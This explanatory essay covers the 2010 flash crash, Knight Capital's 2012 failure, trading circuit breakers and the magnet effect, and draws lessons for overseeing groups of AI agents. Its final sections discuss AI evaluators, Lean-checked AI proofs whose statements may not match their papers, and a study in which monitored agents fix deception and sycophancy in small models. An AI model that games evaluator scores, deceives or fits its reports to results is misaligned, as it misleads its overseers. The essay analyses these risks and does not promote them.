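CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, objected to the official account the day after it appeared. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of volume while the program was running. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program made less than 5% of sales. The program sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group also considered the order a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and said its own systems had worked as designed.

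These figures understate how much the order mattered, because fast traders inflated total volume by passing contracts back and forth. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will also make up less than 5% of current sales whenever volume has nearly doubled since then. It is more informative to compare the order with the number of contracts that other traders were willing to hold. But CME Group is right that the program was not the only seller and that the market was in trouble before the program started.

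Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues made that comparison in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how much they held. Some accounts bought and sold throughout the day but kept small positions. The study classed the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

The order was too large for high-frequency traders and market makers to absorb. High-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never held more than 1,500. By the time of the pause, the selling program had sold roughly six times what both groups together were willing to hold. In the minutes before the crash, investors taking positions for longer than a day sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Other traders bought most of these, and many of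 them were probably arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

The study's best-known finding is that the high-frequency traders behaved as they did on calmer days. When prices collapsed, the second-by-second relationship between price changes and holdings changed significantly for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders. However, shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell significantly further as they sold. According to Kyle's slides, their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

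A regulator who had tested each fast trader earlier in the week of the 2010 crash would have seen much the same behaviour that later accompanied it. For anyone who supervises a group of agents, this is perhaps the most useful result from 2010. The danger arose when a large seller met many traders who all wanted to hold only small positions. The crash is a real example of an emergent failure, although the statistical test covers the fast traders as a group, so it can't show that every firm's program kept to its usual rules.

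#### A trader in London and a simulated market

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade. The government alleged that his orders at one point made up 20–29% of the sell side of the E-mini order book. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea does not settle whether he helped cause the crash.

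Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. Their draft, *The Flash Crash*, has the same title as the later study. They examined the E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond and measured how orders far from the current price affected returns on 34 days. A set of 2,400 sell orders, the typical size of Sarao's, was associated with a price change of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over the next five seconds. The market fell about 500 basis points in the final minutes of the crash. However, the estimate is an average over mostly ordinary conditions and might not hold in a market close to collapse. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can now rule out the possibility that some programs reacted to those distant orders.

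They consider the official explanation sufficient and built a small simulation to show how it could work. Two simulated fast traders share a market with a third agent that represents everyone else and trades at random. If the price falls by two steps in quick succession, a fast trader sells to everyone bidding the highest price and places a new bid one step lower. The other fast trader may then do the same. A crash in this model is a price move of 5% in either direction within about a minute. Each entry in the table is the number of crashes in 100 runs.

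| Chance that the agent standing for everyone else acts next | Balanced buying and selling | Extra selling pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 70% | 11 | 22 |
| 60% | 45 | 54 |
| 50% | 53 | 68 |
| 10% | 80 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 |

The results change abruptly between 80% and 60%, much as activity in a chain reaction does when the branching ratio nears 1. Other traders could leave such a market for some time with little visible effect before a few more departures made it dangerous. But the simulated fast traders follow a rule that produces the hot-potato effect, so the model isn't evidence that real traders followed a similar rule, and its percentages don't apply to a real market.

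Aldrich and colleagues also found that, from 2:42:45, some reports of SPY trades made away from the main exchanges arrived late. For about three and a half minutes nothing marked them as late, so old and current prices appeared side by side. On 6 May there were 878 quarter-second intervals in which reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents. No other day in the sample had more than one. Programs that received two different prices for the same fund might sensibly have stopped trading, which would have removed liquidity when it was most needed. But the frantic trading could equally have caused the late reports.

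In Aldrich and colleagues' data, the market kept falling after E-mini trading resumed from its five-second pause. It began to rise about 15 seconds later, when the late reports also briefly stopped. CME Group credits the pause with giving traders time to bring back liquidity. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that it may have helped only indirectly, by letting the data catch up, though one crash isn't enough evidence to settle which explanation is right.

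#### Broken links between markets

A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019), puts more weight on the links between markets. About a minute before the low point, the prices of the E-mini and SPY stopped moving together. When arbitrage breaks down, a seller can reach only the buyers in one market, and a sale that the whole system could absorb may overwhelm that market. Yueshen's summary for INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, adds that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were also the first to crash. The paper describes its evidence as "suggestive".

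The breakdown cost the large seller an estimated $98.6 million to $229.8 million. At the worst point, E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. The program completed the hedge it was built to make, but it kept selling E-minis at the lower price because nothing in it compared the two prices.

Aldrich and colleagues offer a possible reason for the breakdown. An arbitrageur who buys E-minis and sells SPY makes a profit on paper but builds up a large position on each exchange. The firms that guarantee its trades limit how large these positions can become. During a long fall, many arbitrageurs could have reached their limits at about the same time. Each limit protects a firm and its guarantor, but if all the firms stop together, the market loses the traders who keep E-mini and SPY prices in line. Aldrich and colleagues present this explanation as a conjecture because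 investigators had no access to the firms' internal limits.

The explanations are largely compatible. A large order could have been too much for traders with little capacity, and broken links could have further reduced the number of buyers. Whether that particular order mattered much is still disputed. If it did, a better selling program might have prevented the crash, but if the market was already fragile enough, another large seller could have set off a similar one.

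A comparison with 9 August 2011 gives some support to the first view. Markets were under comparable stress that day and E-mini message traffic set a record, yet trading stayed orderly, so stress and heavy traffic alone were evidently not enough to cause a crash. But the two days differed in many ways besides the large order, and researchers can't rerun 6 May without that order. They also never saw the code of most of the programs involved.

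### Knight Capital, August 2012

Two years later, a single firm, Knight Capital, did comparable damage to itself without a market-wide chain reaction. Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The account of what happened comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

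The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

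In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers planned to delete the old Power Peg code and reused the software switch that had once activated it. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new version. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The new programme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server activated the old code, which could no longer detect when it had finished.

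In about 45 minutes, the malfunctioning router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%.

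Another part of Knight's software had correctly recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. In 2010, by contrast, the selling program responded to a misleading signal. A grants fund could fail much as Knight's router did if one agent recorded that a project had finished but the agent making payments never checked the record.

Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The tool was not connected to the router, so exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but none that would stop the router when the whole firm was taking too much risk.

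Knight's staff then made matters worse. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, so the old code on those servers began to process orders as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so the staff tried to diagnose it while it was still trading.

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders. In its compliance reviews, Knight listed existing controls and checked that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router failed. The SEC announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in 2013 and called the case its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers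 to control such risks.

AI agents would be less likely to make some of these mistakes. An agent could read 97 emails in seconds and might well connect the error message with that week's installation. It would still need permission to disconnect the router, or a reliable way to reach someone with that permission. Knight's staff were present throughout the losses, but an automatic limit on the firm's total position would probably have protected it better than they did.

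### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

The 2010 market recovered because some buyers had their own reasons to think shares were worth more than a cent. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes firms seeing the low prices as an opportunity after the pause and switching their trading systems back on. Traders could make money by correcting the mistaken prices. Nobody can profit by discovering that the grants fund's evaluators have overrated a reading course, so that mistake could last for years.

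People also reversed part of the damage. They had the authority to cancel trades and could compare them with prices from 2:40, just before the worst of the fall. Someone who sold at half the earlier price still had to accept the loss, because the drop was below the 60% threshold for cancellation. The grants fund has nobody to make such a ruling. Even if someone could cancel a payment, that would not give a child back the year she spent on a course that taught her nothing.

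The selling program in 2010 would have continued at almost any price because its rule did not include price. A language-model agent with the same task might notice that the market was collapsing, infer that its client would not want to sell, and stop. This flexibility is an advantage, but it also makes the agent harder to test, because two agents, or the same agent on different days, may interpret "protect the portfolio" differently. Researchers can study these differences directly in experiments with language-model traders, but not in the 2010 records.

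Trading programs also have limited ways to influence one another, because they respond only to orders, prices and sometimes news. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House, sent from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account, caused another flash crash. AI agents can also exchange arguments and instructions, so they can persuade one another, as Nagaraj and Lee include in their model. The firms in the 2010 crash were rivals that had written their own software. If competing programs with different code could all retreat at once, agents built on the same model may be at least as likely to do so, although the trading records don't measure how much a shared model adds to the risk.

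A market crash is easy to detect because everyone can see the price fall. The exchange's safeguard could act within seconds because it had a number to monitor. A failing grants fund might have rising scores and excellent reports, so a safeguard triggered by a sudden drop would never act. However, the fund's quarterly cycle would give an outsider who noticed a problem more time to respond than traders had in 2010.

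INSEAD Knowledge suggests watching for differences in a share's price between exchanges, which might give investors a few minutes' warning of a crash. The grants fund could compare its evaluators' scores with the schools' own reading test results and investigate when the gap between them grew. Researchers would need to study many ordinary days as well as crashes to learn how often price differences give a false warning.

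## What trading halts have and have not achieved

Circuit breakers are rules that automatically pause or slow activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. On 6 May 2010, they seem to have both helped and harmed the market. Prices steadied soon after the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, but trading firms' own automatic pauses took many of the buyers out of the market for individual shares. US markets have used circuit breakers since 1988, but the largest halts have happened on so few days that there is little evidence of their effects.

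### What a circuit breaker has to specify

The designer of a circuit breaker chooses what to measure, how big a change triggers a halt, how much activity to stop and for how long. The designer must also decide what traders may do during the halt, how trading restarts, and who or what orders the halt. These choices differ across three US mechanisms.

| | E-mini pause of 2010 | Limit Up-Limit Down | Market-wide halt |
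|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Futures price | Each share's price against its recent average | S&P 500 against the previous day's close |
| Threshold | A rapid fall, about 5% in 2010 | Usually 5% or 10% | 7%, 13% and 20% |
| Stops | One futures contract | One share or fund, on all exchanges | All US shares and share options |
| Lasts | 5 seconds | 5 minutes, after a 15-second grace period | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% |
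| During the pause | Traders can enter, change and cancel orders | Orders collect for an auction | Most exchanges accept orders and cancellations |
| Restart | Trading resumes | Auction | Auction |
| Who gives the order | Exchange software | The exchange that lists the share | Exchanges, when the index crosses the threshold |

If traders can still enter orders during a pause, bids build up while nobody can sell into them. Longer pauses usually end with a reopening auction, in which the exchange matches the waiting orders at the single price that lets the most shares trade. A large sale in the auction meets all the bids that have arrived over several minutes, whereas in ordinary trading it meets only the bids available at that instant.

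Some exchanges set a range of acceptable prices, called a collar, for the reopening auction and extend the auction if the price would fall outside it. After the US halts of March 2020, funds that reopened with a collar were less likely to be halted again within half an hour, according to the official review of those halts, the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Whether a fund had a collar depended on which exchange listed it, so other differences between the exchanges' funds may explain part of the gap.

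#### Price bands for single shares

Limit Up-Limit Down, which US exchanges phased in from April 2013, applies to each share separately. Software averages the prices of trades over the previous five minutes and blocks any trade too far from that average. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) gives the limit as 5% above or below the average for large or heavily traded shares and 10% for others.

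Suppose such a share has averaged $50, so nobody can trade it below $47.50. If the lowest offer drops to $47.50 and every bid is lower, the share enters a "limit state". Unless the shares on offer at $47.50 are all bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges and then holds an auction. The auction price becomes the new reference price, so the share can still fall a long way in steps. It can also fall a long way without a pause if it falls slowly, because the reference price follows the market down.

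*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) compared the bands with the rule they replaced. The SEC had introduced that rule weeks after the 2010 crash, and it paused trading in a share for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Under the bands, pauses became rarer for large, heavily traded shares and more common for the rest. Cancelled trades, the study's proxy for trades at plainly mistaken prices, did not become rarer overall.

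Most limit states ended within the 15 seconds. After a full pause, prices tended to return to the range that applied before it, which suggests that many pauses interrupted a brief shortage of orders rather than a response to real news. Pauses should help most in that situation, though some of those prices might have recovered just as well without one. Exchanges have changed parts of the scheme since the study.

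#### Halts for the whole market

Under the market-wide rules described in the 2021 review, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

A program checks the index every second and announces when it has fallen far enough to halt trading. The exchanges then send a halt message for each of more than 9,000 shares and funds. In March 2020, staff at the futures exchange CME learned of the halts on a conference call and stopped the related futures by hand, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded during these delays across the four halts. CME has since changed its rules so that futures reopen five minutes before shares, which gives traders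 a price to go by when the share auctions begin.

### Halts that missed and halts that backfired

The first market-wide rules for halting trading followed the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% in a day. The rules set thresholds in index points, the lower of which was 250 points, or a 12% fall in 1988. Share prices then rose so much that when the market reached a raised threshold of 350 points on 27 October 1997, it had fallen only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945.

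Trading stopped for half an hour that afternoon. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow's loss reached 550 points, the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff found little evidence of the kind of buyer shortage that would have justified a halt. The general view afterwards was that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling.

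The exchanges responded in 1998 by raising the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% at its worst, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered one at that point, because the rules did not allow a 10% halt after 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the crash came at about 2:45 p.m. Regulators approved the current thresholds and a later cut-off time in 2012.

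#### 24 August 2015

The new thresholds failed to produce a halt on 24 August 2015 for a different reason. The SEC's research note on that morning, whose main findings appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, traces the failure to old prices in the index. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares partly by hand on turbulent days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the S&P 500. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices. The safeguard was working correctly, but the index showed a fall of 5.2% at worst, while the same shares were down 8% at the prices people were paying.

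This mistake shows what can happen when a required halt does not occur. The SPY fund reached its low by 9:35 and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40, when a 15-minute halt might still have been in force. The comparison is rough because pauses in individual shares were interrupting trading across the market.

Of the 1,278 such pauses that day, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Those products were paused about three times each on average, while the other 80% were not paused at all. One explanation is that traders could not price a fund properly while many of the shares in it were not trading. But a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares was also very volatile, even though all of those shares had opened on time.

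Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of liquidity. The SEC's figures fit this account. In the opening minutes, the quantity of orders for exchange-traded products near the current price was more than 90% below normal. According to a survey reported in InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, fund providers, market makers and exchange officials wanted the price bands changed but did not agree on how.

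#### China, January 2016

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market until the next day. On 4 January 2016, the rule's first day, the index crossed both thresholds, reaching the second seven minutes after trading resumed (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*). On 7 January it crossed both again, and the whole trading session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

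These thresholds were very close to the falls that had stopped the US market in 1997, and the outcome was similar. They were also tight for a market where large daily moves are more common than in the United States. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the halts did not stabilise prices and delayed the market's adjustment to new information.

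### The four halts of March 2020

The US market-wide trading halt took effect on four days in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
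| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index went lower after every halt, but the purpose of a halt is to let buyers and sellers find each other in an orderly way, and bad news about a pandemic ought to lower share prices. The MWCB Working Group judged the halts by that purpose and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of each halt ending. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January. Prices varied less from second to second once trading resumed.

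The calm after the halts is weaker evidence that they worked than it looks. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, and the SEC's note on 2015 found that the first 15 minutes of the day are usually the most volatile, so some of the calm would have come without a halt. The review is also inconsistent about how calm the market became. Its conclusions put volatility after the halts near the levels of January 2020, but its detailed analysis reports that only for exchange-traded products. The volatility of other shares settled at the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks. The halt of 18 March is a better test because it came in the middle of the day, and prices fell further after that reopening before they rallied.

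The group consisted of the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. They know the system very well, and most of them had written or worked under the rules they were assessing.

Outside research is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between bids and offers rose immediately after reopening, but that trading volume rose too, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. It concludes that the halts were helpful on balance. Hui Chen of MIT, who has studied circuit breakers, saw no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold. He suggests in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

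These disagreements are hard to resolve because a market-wide halt stops every share, leaving none for comparison. Researchers could instead compare days when the market just reached the threshold with days when it just missed it. But between the introduction of the single-share bands and the 2021 review, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days. Trading was halted on four of them, so the only near miss was 11 March 2020.

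Pauses in single shares are much easier to study than market-wide halts. In March 2020 they affected over 28% of the shares listed on the two main US exchanges, up from 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Other shares keep trading and can serve as a comparison group. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, made such a comparison with Nasdaq order records and found that the mere existence of the rule changed how traders behaved, which is why they call it a safeguard. But a rule that changes behaviour before it is triggered could also do harm, and most of the academic debate has been about this possibility.

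### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the tendency of prices to move faster towards a known halt threshold as they approach it. A trader who expects a halt may want to sell before it starts. If many traders do this, their selling pushes the price towards the threshold and triggers the halt they expected.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how it can arise among investors who all know the rules and trade sensibly given their beliefs. The 2017 draft describes a simple version of the mechanism, in which some investors are optimistic about a share, others are pessimistic, and the optimists borrow to buy more of it. Trading stops for the rest of the day if the price falls to (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price and α is the largest fall the rule allows.

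Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the two groups think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth. Suppose that after bad news the optimists, who have 90% of the wealth, value it at $100 and the pessimists value it at $90. The price is about $99. If the market is about to close, optimists who bought shares with borrowed money risk owing more than the shares are worth, because they cannot sell during the closure however bad the news becomes. They therefore sell those shares before the close. Only the pessimists can buy them, and they will pay $90.

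If the threshold is $90, the market will close on news that would otherwise have left the price at $99. Each piece of bad news lowers the price both by reducing the share's value and by making a closure more likely, which explains the extra volatility. The effect is stronger when pessimists hold less of the wealth. If each group had half, the price without a breaker would be about $95, so the drop to $90 would be smaller.

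The model implies that records from before a circuit breaker existed will understate how often halts will occur, because nobody was yet selling to avoid one. A designer who relies on those records may set the threshold too tight.

A halt can still leave investors better off overall. In the 2024 version, the result depends on why people trade. A pension fund that sells shares because it can no longer bear the risk is worse off if it has to wait, while an investor who trades on a mistaken belief may benefit from being stopped. A halt does more good when mistaken speculation makes up more of the trading, though a regulator can't easily tell which kind of trading is which while prices are falling. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy adds that circuit breakers tend to look more beneficial in models where some traders know more than others, since a pause gives information time to spread.

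#### Evidence for and against it

Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 by measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market got closer, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and trading increased. Because the test uses every approach to the threshold, it does not have to rely on a handful of halts. But a market near the threshold has already fallen a long way, and markets tend to be more volatile after large falls whether or not a halt is near, so it is hard to be sure how much of the pattern the threshold itself causes.

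*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) found the magnet effect in the Chinese market's minute-by-minute movements around its halts. China also caps how far each share can rise in a day. By one of the study's measures, the pull of that cap on individual shares was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of its halt threshold. This result comes from a small group of shares that hit the cap while the market was collapsing.

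The MWCB Working Group argues that the US thresholds have no magnet effect, meaning that they don't make prices more likely to fall far enough to trigger a halt. The S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7% threshold, and five days later it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. These two near misses show that prices don't always go on to reach a nearby threshold, but they can't show whether the threshold makes that more likely. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) has better evidence. It studied trades and quotes from the same month and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, when the magnet effect predicts a rush to sell. But WFE represents exchanges, which have an interest in the rules they operate.

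The length of the closure may explain part of the conflict. In the 2017 model, investors flee because they will be locked in until the end of the day. The clearest cases of a rush to a threshold, in 1997 and in China, came when the next threshold would close the market for the day. In March 2020 the next halt would have lasted only 15 minutes, which gave investors much less reason to flee. This explanation fits the events, but there are only three. Nobody has seen how US traders would behave close to the 20% threshold, which closes the market for the day, and the Working Group draws no conclusion about it.

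Sifat and Mohamad surveyed the literature and found mixed results. Many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show a rush that lasts minutes, and the rules differ so much between exchanges that a finding from one may not apply to another. They also mention that well-informed traders may stop watching the market closely if they know a halt will alert them to trouble, which leaves less liquidity between halts.

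#### Measuring something other than price

If trading halts at a set price, investors can see how close the market is to that price and race each other to sell before the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) proposes halting trading when volatility reaches a set level instead. In the paper's model, this reduces the extra volatility that a price threshold causes. The paper describes the proposal as a first step, and a known volatility threshold could presumably also attract some early selling.

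In Vereckey's article, Chen makes a related recommendation that regulators look for direct signs of disorder as well as at the price, because a large fall may be a correct response to terrible news. In 2010, bids in the E-mini market almost disappeared, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. A rule based on such signs might have halted trading that afternoon and avoided some of the halts in March 2020. But it would need good data at times when data tend to be late, as they were in 2010 and 2015.

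### When every firm pauses for itself

The 2010 investigation found that private circuit breakers caused much of the damage in individual shares. Its executive summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), describes how automated systems at many firms stopped when prices moved beyond limits the firms had set. These pauses were sensible, because the firms wanted their staff to check what was happening before the programs lost more money.

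The staff had good reasons to be careful. The prices might have been data errors, some firms were near their own risk limits, and others doubted that their systems could cope with the volume. Because so many different securities were falling together, several firms feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms resumed trading with lower bids or smaller orders. Others traded by hand, so they could follow only a few shares. A significant number left the market completely.

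After the buyers left, automatic sell orders from small investors kept arriving. The trading firms that normally filled these orders for brokers began sending them to the exchanges instead, where there were fewer and fewer bids. Many orders were then matched with "stub quotes", which were bids as low as a cent. Market makers posted them only because the rules required them to quote a price at all times, but did not require that price to be useful. The SEC later banned stub quotes.

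Even the power to cancel bad trades discouraged buyers on 6 May, because nobody knew in advance which trades the exchanges would cancel. A firm that bought a share at an absurdly low price and sold it elsewhere could have the purchase cancelled and still be bound by the sale. The SEC approved clearer rules for cancelling trades that September.

The official report concludes that one firm's withdrawal may matter little, but many withdrawals at once can cause a liquidity crisis. Suppose 20 firms supply most of the bids for a share, and each pauses on 1% of trading days. If they all pause after the same fall in price, all 20 will be missing on two or three days a year, when sellers need them most. Each firm's own record would look the same whether or not the firms paused together, as with the grants fund's three evaluators.

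In the share market, each firm that paused protected itself but left the remaining buyers facing more of the selling, which gave them a reason to pause too. An exchange-wide pause avoids this problem because it also stops the sellers. During the five-second pause in the E-mini market, bids could return without anyone selling into them.

The same thing could happen in the grants fund without any fall in prices. Suppose its ten project agents all buy tutoring software from the same company, and each stops paying whenever the service looks unreliable. When one agent stops, it protects the fund's money. If the software fails for an hour and all ten stop, the company may lose most of its income, lay off the people who could have fixed the fault, and leave every child in the programme without lessons. A donor who tested each agent's stopping rule separately would probably have approved all ten.

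## Experiments on AI systems that judge AI work

An exchange can halt trading automatically because it can monitor prices. The grants fund has only its evaluators' scores, so any alarm based on them will be no more reliable than the evaluators. The evaluators' value depends on how often they are right and whether they make different mistakes from the agents whose work they score. Both vary greatly with the kind of judge. Programs that check mathematical proofs are extremely reliable, but most language models that choose between research proposals do no better than chance.

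### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel verifies that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the result, so Lean provides an independent check even when an AI system wrote the entire proof.

Agents can work for days with this kind of feedback. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, spent 11 days translating the theorem's proof into Lean. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had needed months to verify the original 129-page proof from 1995.

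In that project, people already knew the theorem was true. In a later case, AI produced a new result about the problem 3-SAT. This problem gives a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and asks whether some setting of the switches meets them all. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which two computer scientists proposed in 1999, said that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm that takes 2 to some power steps, where the power grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while generating 14 million tokens, or fragments of text. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's model independently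 found a similar algorithm.

Loops like this can run unattended because failed attempts do no damage. In the earlier model of selection by score, a wide search became dangerous when bad projects occasionally received large undeserved bonuses. A sound proof checker gives no such bonuses, so extra attempts use computing power without lowering the quality of the proofs that pass. The checker could have a bug, but people can guard against that by running several checkers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills 17.4 million lines of Lean and passed six checkers.

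#### Proving the right statement

The Lean kernel cannot confirm that the theorem in the file is the intended one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for the 3-SAT proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". AI models compared the Lean version with the printed one, and other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof reviewed it, so this part of the process still depends on AI judgement.

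OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper gives, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The slower time is still fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with this weaker bound (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*).

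A more important mismatch may be between the theorem stated in a machine-checked file and the one claimed in the accompanying paper. Novaknown reports that the two differed in about 38 of 290 files from OpenAI, or 13%. Running Lean again would not expose the problem, because a file can contain a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

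Volunteers have narrowed the gap between the 3-SAT papers and the Lean versions of their proofs. Both Lean versions counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for something closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, published machine checks that connect the two. Claude agents wrote the connection, and some of its steps are still in prose. Toledo says the match between Lean's definition of the hypothesis and the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

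People still have to check the statement, but that is a much smaller job than checking the proof. Anthropic keeps the file containing the statement short so that a reader can check it, whereas nobody could read the proof's 17.4 million lines. Spending an hour on the statement may be more useful than spending a month sampling the proof.

A correct theorem can also be useless for a particular purpose. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The theorem removes an assumption behind hundreds of papers, but it wouldn't help a company that wanted faster scheduling software. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. According to Novaknown, Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to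 be in earlier papers.

The grants fund cannot use a proof checker, because nobody knows how to express "this child understands what she reads" as a theorem. It could use test scores, which are easier to obtain but also easier to game.

### Measured targets

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying harmful requests. Researchers had already built benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) for these faults.

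For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent looked at the literature and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. The system froze the paper before any results came in, so the agent could not change its explanation to fit them. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome.

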